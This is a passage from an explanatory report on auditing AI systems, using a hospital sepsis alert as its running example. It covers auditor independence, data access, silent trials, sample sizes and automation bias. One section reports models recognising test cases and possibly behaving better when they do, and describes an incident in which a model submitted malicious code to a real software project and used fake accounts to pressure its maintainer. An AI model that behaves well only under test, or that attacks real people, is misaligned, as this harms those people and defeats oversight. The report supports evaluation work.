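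Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what share of faults different audits would report, using assumed rather than measured inputs. Their example is the audit of an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. They consider four types of fault, such as a duplicate invoice that the agent missed or a log that an operator rewrote. In one arrangement, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They calculate that this audit would report 5.9% of the missed faults in two of the types and none in the other two. An outside firm with another supplier's model, a rule-based check and tamper-proof records would report at least 77.3% of each type. The 5.9% comes from multiplying an assumed 60% chance that the team reports what it finds by a 9.9% chance that the second agent finds it, which assumes that 90% of misses are shared. Other plausible values give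 results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The calculation's assumption that an outside firm paid by its client has a 90% chance of reporting a fault it finds looks too high in light of the evidence from Gujarat. Under Gujarat's old system, 44% of back-check readings broke the limits, but auditors reported only about 16% of readings as violations, which suggests that they reported little more than a third of the violations. The comparison is rough because some auditors probably never took the readings, but replacing 90% with 35% would cut the outside firm's result from 77.3% to about 30%.

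The overall grade also hides large differences between audits. In the same calculation, audits with grade 1 detect from none to 51.6% of the faults in their worst category, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want every report to publish all three grades.

### Who should pay

Kalkar and colleagues look to other industries for ways to separate payment from choice.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Weak point |
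|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client contract, as in many AI audits | The audited firm | The audited firm | The firm can shop for a lenient auditor |
| "Skilled person" review, which the UK's financial regulator can require | The regulator or the firm | The firm | The old conflict returns if the firm chooses |
| User fee, as for US drug approvals since 1992 | Nobody, because a public agency does the review | The applicants | It needs an agency able to do the work |
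| Trust, as for Meta's Oversight Board | The trust | The company, initially $130 million over six years | The company has to keep topping it up |
| Mandatory pooled fund, as proposed for AI | A separate administrator | All the firms covered, through a levy | It needs a law and new institutions |

They favour the pooled fund. Its administrator would choose among qualified bidders by expertise, security and conflicts of interest, and would compare prices only among bids that were good enough. A company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay auditors as they completed agreed stages of work, and would pay no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto.

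Kalkar and colleagues propose paying auditors for using certified staff and following the approved plan, and having an oversight body inspect a sample of finished audits. Gujarat's scheme instead based its bonus on whether the auditor's numbers matched someone else's measurements, which seems harder to satisfy with paperwork. The protected reserve could fund that kind of re-measurement.

Money is only one of the ties between auditors and companies. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who hold shares in the audited company or have close relatives who do, and forbid auditing organisations from selling advice to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. None of these rules covers evaluators who trained with a company's staff, have the same friends and think about risk in the same way.

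A single hospital can't create a national fund, but it could copy much of what Gujarat did. Someone outside the department that wants the alert could choose the auditor, for a fee that is set in advance and covers all the work. The hospital could commit to publishing the result whatever it is, and set aside money for a second team to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the record reviews. Nobody has tested this arrangement for AI.

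### Access, secrecy and security

An auditor can be independent of the organisation it audits and still fail for lack of data. In Kalkar and colleagues' Michigan case, the auditor general was a state auditor, not a contractor hired by the unemployment agency, but still could not get reliable data from the agency, which depended in turn on its developer, FAST Enterprises.

Buyers are best placed to prevent this before they sign the contract, while they can still choose another supplier. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing that the law require developers to share information with the auditors of organisations that use their systems.

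The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Measuring the sepsis alert's sensitivity requires the scores from the silent trial and the patients' records, but not access to the model's internals. Checking which version produced the scores requires the supplier's configuration records. Judging whether the supplier would notice and report a fault probably requires interviewing the supplier's staff.

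*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels that link auditors' access to the confidence they can have in their findings. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest they could rule out any serious deception. It recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two are not yet feasible. Wide access isn't enough by itself because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the company may have altered the files an auditor reads.

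Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A leak could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model, and a hospital has to protect its patients' records. *Frontier AI Auditing* and Kalkar and colleagues propose several remedies between them:

- security checks on the auditing organisation and its staff;
- confidentiality agreements, with loss of the auditor's licence for breaking them;
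- controlled environments that restrict copying;
- on-site viewing of the most sensitive material by a few members of the audit team;
- AI-generated summaries of material that is too sensitive to share.

The summaries look like the weakest of these. If the company's own model writes them, the auditor is relying on the audited company's account, which leaves out whatever that model tends to miss. Auditors also create a risk when they use AI themselves. Tam warns that sending confidential records to an outside AI service breaches the conditions of their release, however good the other protections are. The sepsis auditor would therefore have to run any AI tool inside the hospital's secure environment.

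Audits also need someone to settle disputes. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a company that objects to a request must offer an alternative, and an arbitrator decides whether the alternative is adequate. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, while the public would get a statement of the scope, the overall result and its limits. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no tested standard for how much protection confidential information needs. Companies would refuse access if the protection were too weak, but they could use excessive protection to hide findings.

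### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors can get deeper access by working inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that pre-release tests through an outside interface miss risks that depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. They propose giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have to systems, staff and documents, under stronger security controls than outside access allows. They recommend starting with how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

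In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide them. Kalkar and colleagues object that this invites capture, in which an overseer starts serving the interests of those it oversees. They fear that embedding will make it normal to evaluate AI on the developers' terms, with developers shaping the questions, access and standard of evidence. Hospitals and other users would then get answers to questions that mattered mainly to developers.

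By October 2026, Reuters was reporting the first public test, a fight over which of the evaluators' findings would be published. Kalkar and colleagues think this fight already threatens the evaluators' independence. They also criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague.

There is a strong case for embedding evaluators to improve their access, since they can watch a monitoring system at work instead of relying on a description of it. But embedding doesn't change who pays them, and it may make an unwelcome report harder to write. Payment from an outside fund and a right to publish, both agreed before there are any findings, would address much of this objection. Rotating the evaluators might also help, though Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop its auditors from filing false reports.

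### Audits that give false assurance

A weak audit can do harm by making people stop looking for problems. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning. A law or policy that calls for one may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous outside review with access to the data. A company can therefore assess itself and let the public assume that it passed a rigorous outside review. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that a finished audit can then protect a system from further questions. Managers cite it as proof of due diligence, and the people affected by the system have little left to appeal to.

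Both pieces are arguments, and neither measures how often this happens with AI. Rules on independence may not prevent it. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools covers who controls the auditor but not shared models or alterable records.

In Gujarat, where the accuracy of audits has been measured, auditors held certificates and filed their reports in the official format. According to their reports, most of the plants were within the limits. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. One warning sign was the price, which was too low to pay for the measurements. A hospital board can make the same check on the audit of its sepsis alert. If the fee wouldn't cover the doctors' time for reviewing the trial's 10,000 patient records, the board should ask how the auditor decided who had sepsis.

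## Tests before the protocol affects decisions

The hospital can use four kinds of test to gather much of the evidence for its audit before any nurse sees an alert. They range from tests on invented cases to tests on live patients, and the later ones are more realistic but usually slower.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Invented cases with known acceptable responses | The share of responses that break a rule, and which rule | Bad arithmetic, forbidden actions, mishandled missing data | Problems that nobody thought to write down; how often a failure would happen in practice |
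| External validation on past records | The unchanged model and old cases from another hospital | Sensitivity, false alarms and calibration at that hospital | Reliance on the patients or habits of the place where the model was built | Late or broken data feeds |
| Validation on later data | The unchanged model and newer cases from the same hospital | The same measures for the newer period | Reliance on old codes, laboratory methods or treatments | Problems at other hospitals; late or broken data feeds |
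| Silent trial | Live cases, with the output hidden from staff | Scores as they would have arrived, and later the outcomes | Missing inputs, warnings that come too late, too many alerts | How staff respond to the alerts |

### Written scenarios

*Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) applied scenario tests to investment advice. Each scenario fixes an investor's holdings, cash, permitted securities and trading fees, and a program checks whether the advice follows the rules. In one, the investor has $900 and the broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. A single $900 order costs $2.50 and two $450 orders cost $5, so the program rejects any advice to split the money.

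Barbieri and colleagues score validity, the share of runs that break no rule, separately from agreement with a fixed reference policy. They ran five advisers, each programmed to behave in a particular way, through 120 scenarios five times. The adviser that agreed most with the reference policy, at 94%, broke a rule in 42% of its runs because it chose the right securities but then split the orders. An auditor who measured only agreement would have approved it. A comparable hospital system would agree with doctors about who has sepsis but recommend a drug to which the patient is allergic.

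The 42% doesn't measure how often real products fail, because the researchers built that adviser to fail. They also tested two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on 24 scenarios designed to make the fee arithmetic matter, running each scenario three times. Given only the case, GPT-5.5 produced valid advice in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 53%. Adding the rules to the prompt barely changed this (58% and 57%). Validity rose to 100% and 99% when ordinary software did the arithmetic and supplied the answers, so the test also pointed to a fix. Both models had earlier passed all three scenarios of an easier pilot, which shows that passing easy cases can be weak evidence of how a model will do on harder ones.

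The test itself can also be faulty. Barbieri and colleagues at first set a length limit that cut off one model's answers, and their software recorded the truncated answers as refusals to give advice. An auditor should read a sample of the failures before counting them.

For the sepsis alert, useful scenarios would include a laboratory feed that has stopped, a temperature entered in Fahrenheit, and a child registered as an adult. These tests take little enough work to repeat with every new version. But the pass rate depends on the mix of scenarios. Barbieri and colleagues wrote ten for each of 12 categories, whereas in real use one category might come up every day and another once a year, so a system that passes 95% of the scenarios could fail far more or far less than 5% of real cases.

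### Past records, from elsewhere and from later

A test on past records is only informative if the model has not learned from the same patients. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns that when recordings of one person appear in both the training and the test data, a model can learn to recognise the person instead of the disease. It describes a study that detected Parkinson's disease from voice recordings and placed all of each person's recordings in either the training or the test data. Accuracy was 83% to 87%, lower than in many studies that split the recordings at random.

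Even when training and test data are cleanly split, a model often performs worse at another institution. In the same review, a model for coronary artery disease fell from an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.83, and one that detects chronic kidney disease from heart tracings fell from 0.885 to 0.861. A liver fibrosis model scored 0.816 on data like those used to build it, but 0.746 and 0.793 in two other populations. The auditor should compare the external result with the hospital's requirement rather than reject a model for a modest fall, since the model may still meet that requirement.

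Many models never get past internal tests. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery. Only 15 tested the main model on data from a later period, at another centre or through independent investigators, and only nine reported calibration. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 reports on AI that identifies anatomy during gallbladder surgery and found that 24 had not gone beyond internal tests.

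Products already on sale are not always well tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 commercial systems that analyse eye images, seven of which had no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. Of the 131 studies of the other 29, 38% were independent of the manufacturer and 27% reported the model's version. Without the version, a buyer can't tell whether a study's results apply to the product being sold.

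Validation on later data is often the easier test to arrange, because the hospital already holds the records. The hospital has to split them by date. If the test cases are a random sample from the same months as the training cases, they share the same laboratory methods and treatment habits, and the test can't show what happens when those change. The test should measure calibration as well as ranking. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate medical AI after building it, describes one study in which calibration deteriorated while ranking stayed fairly stable.

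Neither kind of test shows when each piece of data would have reached the model. A blood result time-stamped 9:00 may not have appeared in the record system until 11:00, but a test on old records can easily treat it as available at 9:00.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Version 1 was a form of logistic regression that used the same fixed weights at every hospital. The University of Michigan validation mentioned earlier, which had disappointing results, followed in 2021.

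Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) restate the main figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it identified 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Part of the explanation may be that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise too late for the warning to be useful. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tested this by counting only predictions made before treatment began. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies, and the study with 0.83 identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. An audit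 plan should therefore specify the definition of sepsis and the latest moment at which a prediction still counts.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the outside results were close to the developer's. Dutta and colleagues suggest that local training may be the reason.

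Although version 2 ranked patients better, most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold in each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so the alert could perform very differently at a hospital that used another's threshold.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught 0.60 × 0.70, or about 42%, of the cases there. The 42% is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how many patients the alert would help.

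Version 2 was already sending alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study used to identify sepsis. The alerts might therefore have helped create the recorded cases that made them look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates hardly changed after version 2 went live, which is evidence against a large effect. They write that testing both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

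### Silent trials

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the hidden scores, so the scores can't change the outcomes the auditor uses to judge them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) give "shadow trial" as another name for this kind of test.

Dutta and colleagues ran such a trial of Epic's version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US. They trained the model on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the software kept the scores hidden. The trial covered 198,494 visits to nine hospitals, so it also tested the model on a large set of data from after the training period.

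Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC was 0.89. At a threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases. It also flagged 21% of all visits, about 42,000, of which only 11% involved sepsis. This averaged roughly 250 flagged patients a day over the 168-day trial, or 28 per hospital. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct. The hospitals learned this without interrupting nurses.

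The trial also measured how much warning staff would have had before the first culture or antibiotic. The median was 3.4 hours, but for a quarter of the correctly flagged patients, staff would have had less than an hour.

The headline AUROC overstated how well the alert worked for admitted patients, because about two-thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. Among admitted patients, the AUROC was 0.75. To catch 69% of the sepsis cases in that group, the alert would have had to flag 36% of the group. A hospital that wants the alert mainly for admitted patients should use these figures.

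The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. Under a definition used for public-health surveillance, the AUROC for all visits was 0.85, and at the balanced threshold fewer than 6% of the flagged patients had sepsis. All the definitions in the trial used electronic records, so they could miss patients whose sepsis nobody had suspected. In the invented hospital's plan, doctors read the records, which reduces this problem.

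El Arab and colleagues looked for studies that evaluated medical AI after its development. Their search, which ran to February 2026, returned 1,214 records, and 18 studies qualified. They describe two in which a model ran on live cases with its output hidden from clinicians. In one, *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), a model for a kidney condition in children did markedly worse when it first ran silently. In the other, the performance of a blood-culture model stayed stable.

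Two out of 18 suggests that published silent trials are uncommon, but it doesn't show how many hospitals run them, because the review left out unpublished hospital reports and regulators' files. It also missed the Mass General Brigham trial, which appeared after the search ended. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes another silent run, in which a children's hospital stored predictions of length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an international review of silent trials found no clear guidelines and large differences in how researchers run them.

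### How many cases are enough

Suppose the hospital claims that a serious software failure, such as attaching a score to the wrong patient, happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no failures in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the bound becomes the rate at which one failure or none would have a 5% chance. This bound is higher, so the hospital needs more cases to reach the same target.

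| Failures observed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cases needed to support "under 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | about 6,300 |

The auditor has to choose the number of cases before starting. Suppose the plan is 3,000 cases, one fails, and the hospital continues to 4,740. The hospital now has two chances to pass, and if the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of wrongly passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

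A good system can also fail this test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the maximum claimed, the system has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. A hospital that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test that allows some.

For a claim about patients with sepsis, only sepsis cases count toward the required sample size. At a base rate of 7%, the hospital has to include about 4,300 patients to find 300 with sepsis. At 3%, it needs 10,000. With 300 sepsis cases, an observed sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which would only just support the audit plan's claim of at least 75%. No sepsis model described here comes close to missing fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients with sepsis. To show that the alert meets that standard, the hospital would need 3,000 sepsis cases without a miss, or about 43,000 patients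 in total.

Cases also have to be independent. At Michigan, version 2 of Epic's model produced a median of 93 scores per patient, so 3,000 scores might come from about 32 people. Scenario tests have the same problem. Each of Barbieri and colleagues' artificial advisers produced 600 outputs from only 120 scenarios, and one adviser broke no rules. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real cases, the upper bound on that adviser's rate of rule-breaking would be 3/120, or 2.5%, rather than 3/600.

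The same calculation should also be applied to small checks within a large study. Dutta and colleagues confirmed the accuracy of their data extraction and sepsis labels by reviewing 35 patient records. Even if all 35 were right, the error rate could still be about 8%. Such calculations are not routine. Only 22% of the 131 studies of eye-imaging products included a sample-size calculation.

### When a model recognises the test

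These tests assume that a system treats test cases as it would treat real ones. A conventional sepsis score does, because the same inputs always produce the same score. A large language model may behave more cautiously than it would in real use if it detects signs that a case is artificial, which can include a tidy story, an invented company name or an unusually tempting opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that models increasingly detect artificial cases, and it advises caution in interpreting its own results partly for this reason.

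An incident at the institute shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 that gave AI agents access to the open internet, with some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A model's answers about what it would do in a scenario are therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it has the tools to act.

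Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The lower attack rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the sample-size calculation. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the test cases and never fails in those. If a run of 3,000 cases produces no failures, only 600 of them show how the model behaves when it sees no sign of a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 3/600, or 1 in 200, instead of 1 in 1,000. In practice the auditor wouldn't know what share of the cases the model recognised, and running more cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

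More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test runs that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. An auditor could build scenarios from real patient records, use the planned service's instructions and tools, and check whether the model can distinguish these scenarios from real use. A silent trial is more realistic still because its cases are real, although a model that acts over several steps might notice that nobody responds. For language models, clean pre-launch results are best treated as provisional until the hospital can compare them with behaviour in use.

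Realistic tests can be dangerous if the system can act on the outside world. Anthropic reports four other incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Before testing an AI agent, the auditor should confirm that its outside connections are closed, because otherwise even an invented scenario can affect real people.

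## Testing the people and the system together

A silent trial can show that the sepsis alert is accurate, but not whether patients do better once nurses can see it. Suppose that without any alert, staff at the invented hospital treat 50% of sepsis cases in time. The hospital then introduces the alert, which flags 80% of cases. Staff treat 70% of the flagged cases and 40% of the unflagged ones in time, so the protocol as a whole reaches

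0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64

or 64%, a large improvement. After months of false alarms, nurses start to respond more slowly, and the 70% falls to 50%:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.48

The hospital now does worse than it did without the tool, although the model is as accurate as it was on its first day. Staff treat 336 of 700 patients with sepsis in time, compared with 350 before the hospital had the alert and 448 when the alert was new.

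To break even, the protocol needs staff to treat 52.5% of flagged cases in time. If a more sensitive model flagged 90% of cases but staff still treated only half of those in time, the overall share treated in time would be 49%, which isn't enough. If the hospital got the extra sensitivity by lowering the alert threshold, nurses would also face more false alarms and might respond to even fewer alerts.

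The 40% for unflagged cases is harder to interpret. Nurses may have relaxed because no alert appeared, or the model may miss the same unusual cases that people miss. If staff without the alert had already treated 40% of these cases in time and 52.5% of the others, their total would also have been 50%, and the alert would have done the unflagged patients no harm. To distinguish between these explanations, the hospital needs a comparison group for whom the software calculates a score but hides it from staff.

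### How staff go wrong, and how to measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

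Auditors can test the people and the system together by planting errors in the system's output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

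Every group in that trial worked with AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below that baseline. Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

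These experiments show that the bias exists, but not how large it would be on a ward. The mammogram system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases. People might be less watchful if errors were rarer. The invented hospital can measure the bias among its own nurses with little extra work by adding false alerts and unflagged sepsis cases to the exercise with 300 past cases in its audit plan. A second group of nurses should work through the same cases without alerts.

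Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response as alerts accumulate, especially false ones. An auditor can look for it by plotting the response rate against the number of alerts a nurse has already had that shift, and against the months since launch. The overall override rate is a poor measure of fatigue. In the earlier example, nurses dismissed 56 of 560 true alerts and 465 of 930 false ones, which is 35% of all alerts. If they had dismissed 35% at random, the override rate would have been the same, but they would have dismissed 196 true alerts, and the share of sepsis patients who reached a doctor because of an alert would have fallen from 72% to 52%. The auditor therefore has to count correct and mistaken overrides separately, which requires doctors to review the records of patients whose alerts the nurses dismissed.

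Both very short and very long times per case can indicate a problem. A nurse who dismisses an alert within two seconds probably hasn't looked at the patient. One who spends ten minutes on each alert may be neglecting other patients, so the auditor should time whole shifts as well as individual alerts.

The auditor can measure false reassurance, the omission error described above, by comparing unflagged patients with sepsis in the group with hidden scores and the group with visible alerts. If staff treat 40% of these patients in time when the alert is on and 50% when it is hidden, nurses are relying on the absence of an alert.

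Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. The hospital can test nurses on fresh cases without the alert, once before launch and then every few months, and compare them with nurses elsewhere who have never used the alert. Without the test before launch, a hospital could misjudge its tool. If the nurses' unaided rate fell from 50% to 45%, a protocol that reached 48% would look better than no tool, even though it had made the hospital worse than it was before launch.

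### Which comparison each design makes

Auditors can compare three ways of deciding: people alone, the system alone, and people with the system. Comparing the combination with people alone shows whether to introduce the system, and comparing it with the system alone shows whether human review adds anything.

An early trial shows why the third group matters. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave written cases to 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors who could use it left most of its advantage unused. Without the model-only result, the trial would have suggested that the model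 had little to offer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial, which revealed information to doctors step by step, found a modest benefit.

Written cases leave out interruptions, tired staff and patients who forget to mention a symptom. Several designs test a protocol on live cases.

| Design | What it compares | Main difficulty |
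|---|---|---|
| Small live study | The same staff's decisions before and after seeing the output, or one department before and after launch | Too few cases to detect rare harms; in a before-and-after study, other changes may explain the result |
| Trial randomised by case | Cases where staff see the output and cases where the same staff don't | Staff may carry over what they learn from the tool |
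| Trial randomised by clinician | Clinicians with the tool and colleagues without it | Colleagues share patients and advice |
| Cluster trial | Whole wards or hospitals with and without the tool | It needs many wards, because patients in one ward have staff and habits in common |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Wards that have started using the tool and wards still waiting, with start dates in random order | Analysts have to separate the tool's effect from other changes during the rollout, such as a flu season |

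Randomising the sepsis alert by patient would be risky, because a nurse who saw no alert might feel reassured even though the software had switched it off for that patient. The hospital could randomise by week instead, so that everyone knows whether the alert is on.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 64%, the hospital would need about 190 sepsis patients in each group if their outcomes were independent. Patients treated in the same week share staff and workload, so each one adds less information, and the formula for auditors of the same kind applies here too. A six-month pilot with 28,000 patients would include about 75 sepsis cases a week. If outcomes within a week had a correlation of 0.02, those 75 cases would provide as much information as about 30 independent patients, and 13 weeks with the alert on would provide as much as about 390.

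The planned pilot is therefore large enough to answer the question, but only if the alert is off for the other 13 weeks. With the alert always on, the pilot can show whether the alert brings 70% of sepsis patients to a doctor's attention, but not whether more of them get timely treatment than before. The weeks off would also give nurses a rest from false alarms, so this design could underestimate their fatigue.

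### Better notes and better care

Some of the most favourable evidence for AI comes from Nairobi, where the clinic company Penda Health built a tool called AI Consult. A language model checks the notes of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to request advice from the first version, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background.

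OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI supplied the model and was a partner in the study, though independent doctors judged the errors. Sofi writes in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and that managers had to coach them and track the ignored alerts. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

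Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in the same network. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days (such as death or unresolved symptoms), occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

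The trial is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Few hospitals could run a trial of that size, so most will have to rely partly on measures of the care itself.

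By those measures the tool did well. Doctors who rated 2,000 of the trial's records found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost four cents per patient.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, gives a reason to be careful with ratings based on records. Community health workers drafted a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the advice improved care in 95% of visits. The doctors saw little or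 no improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was about one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

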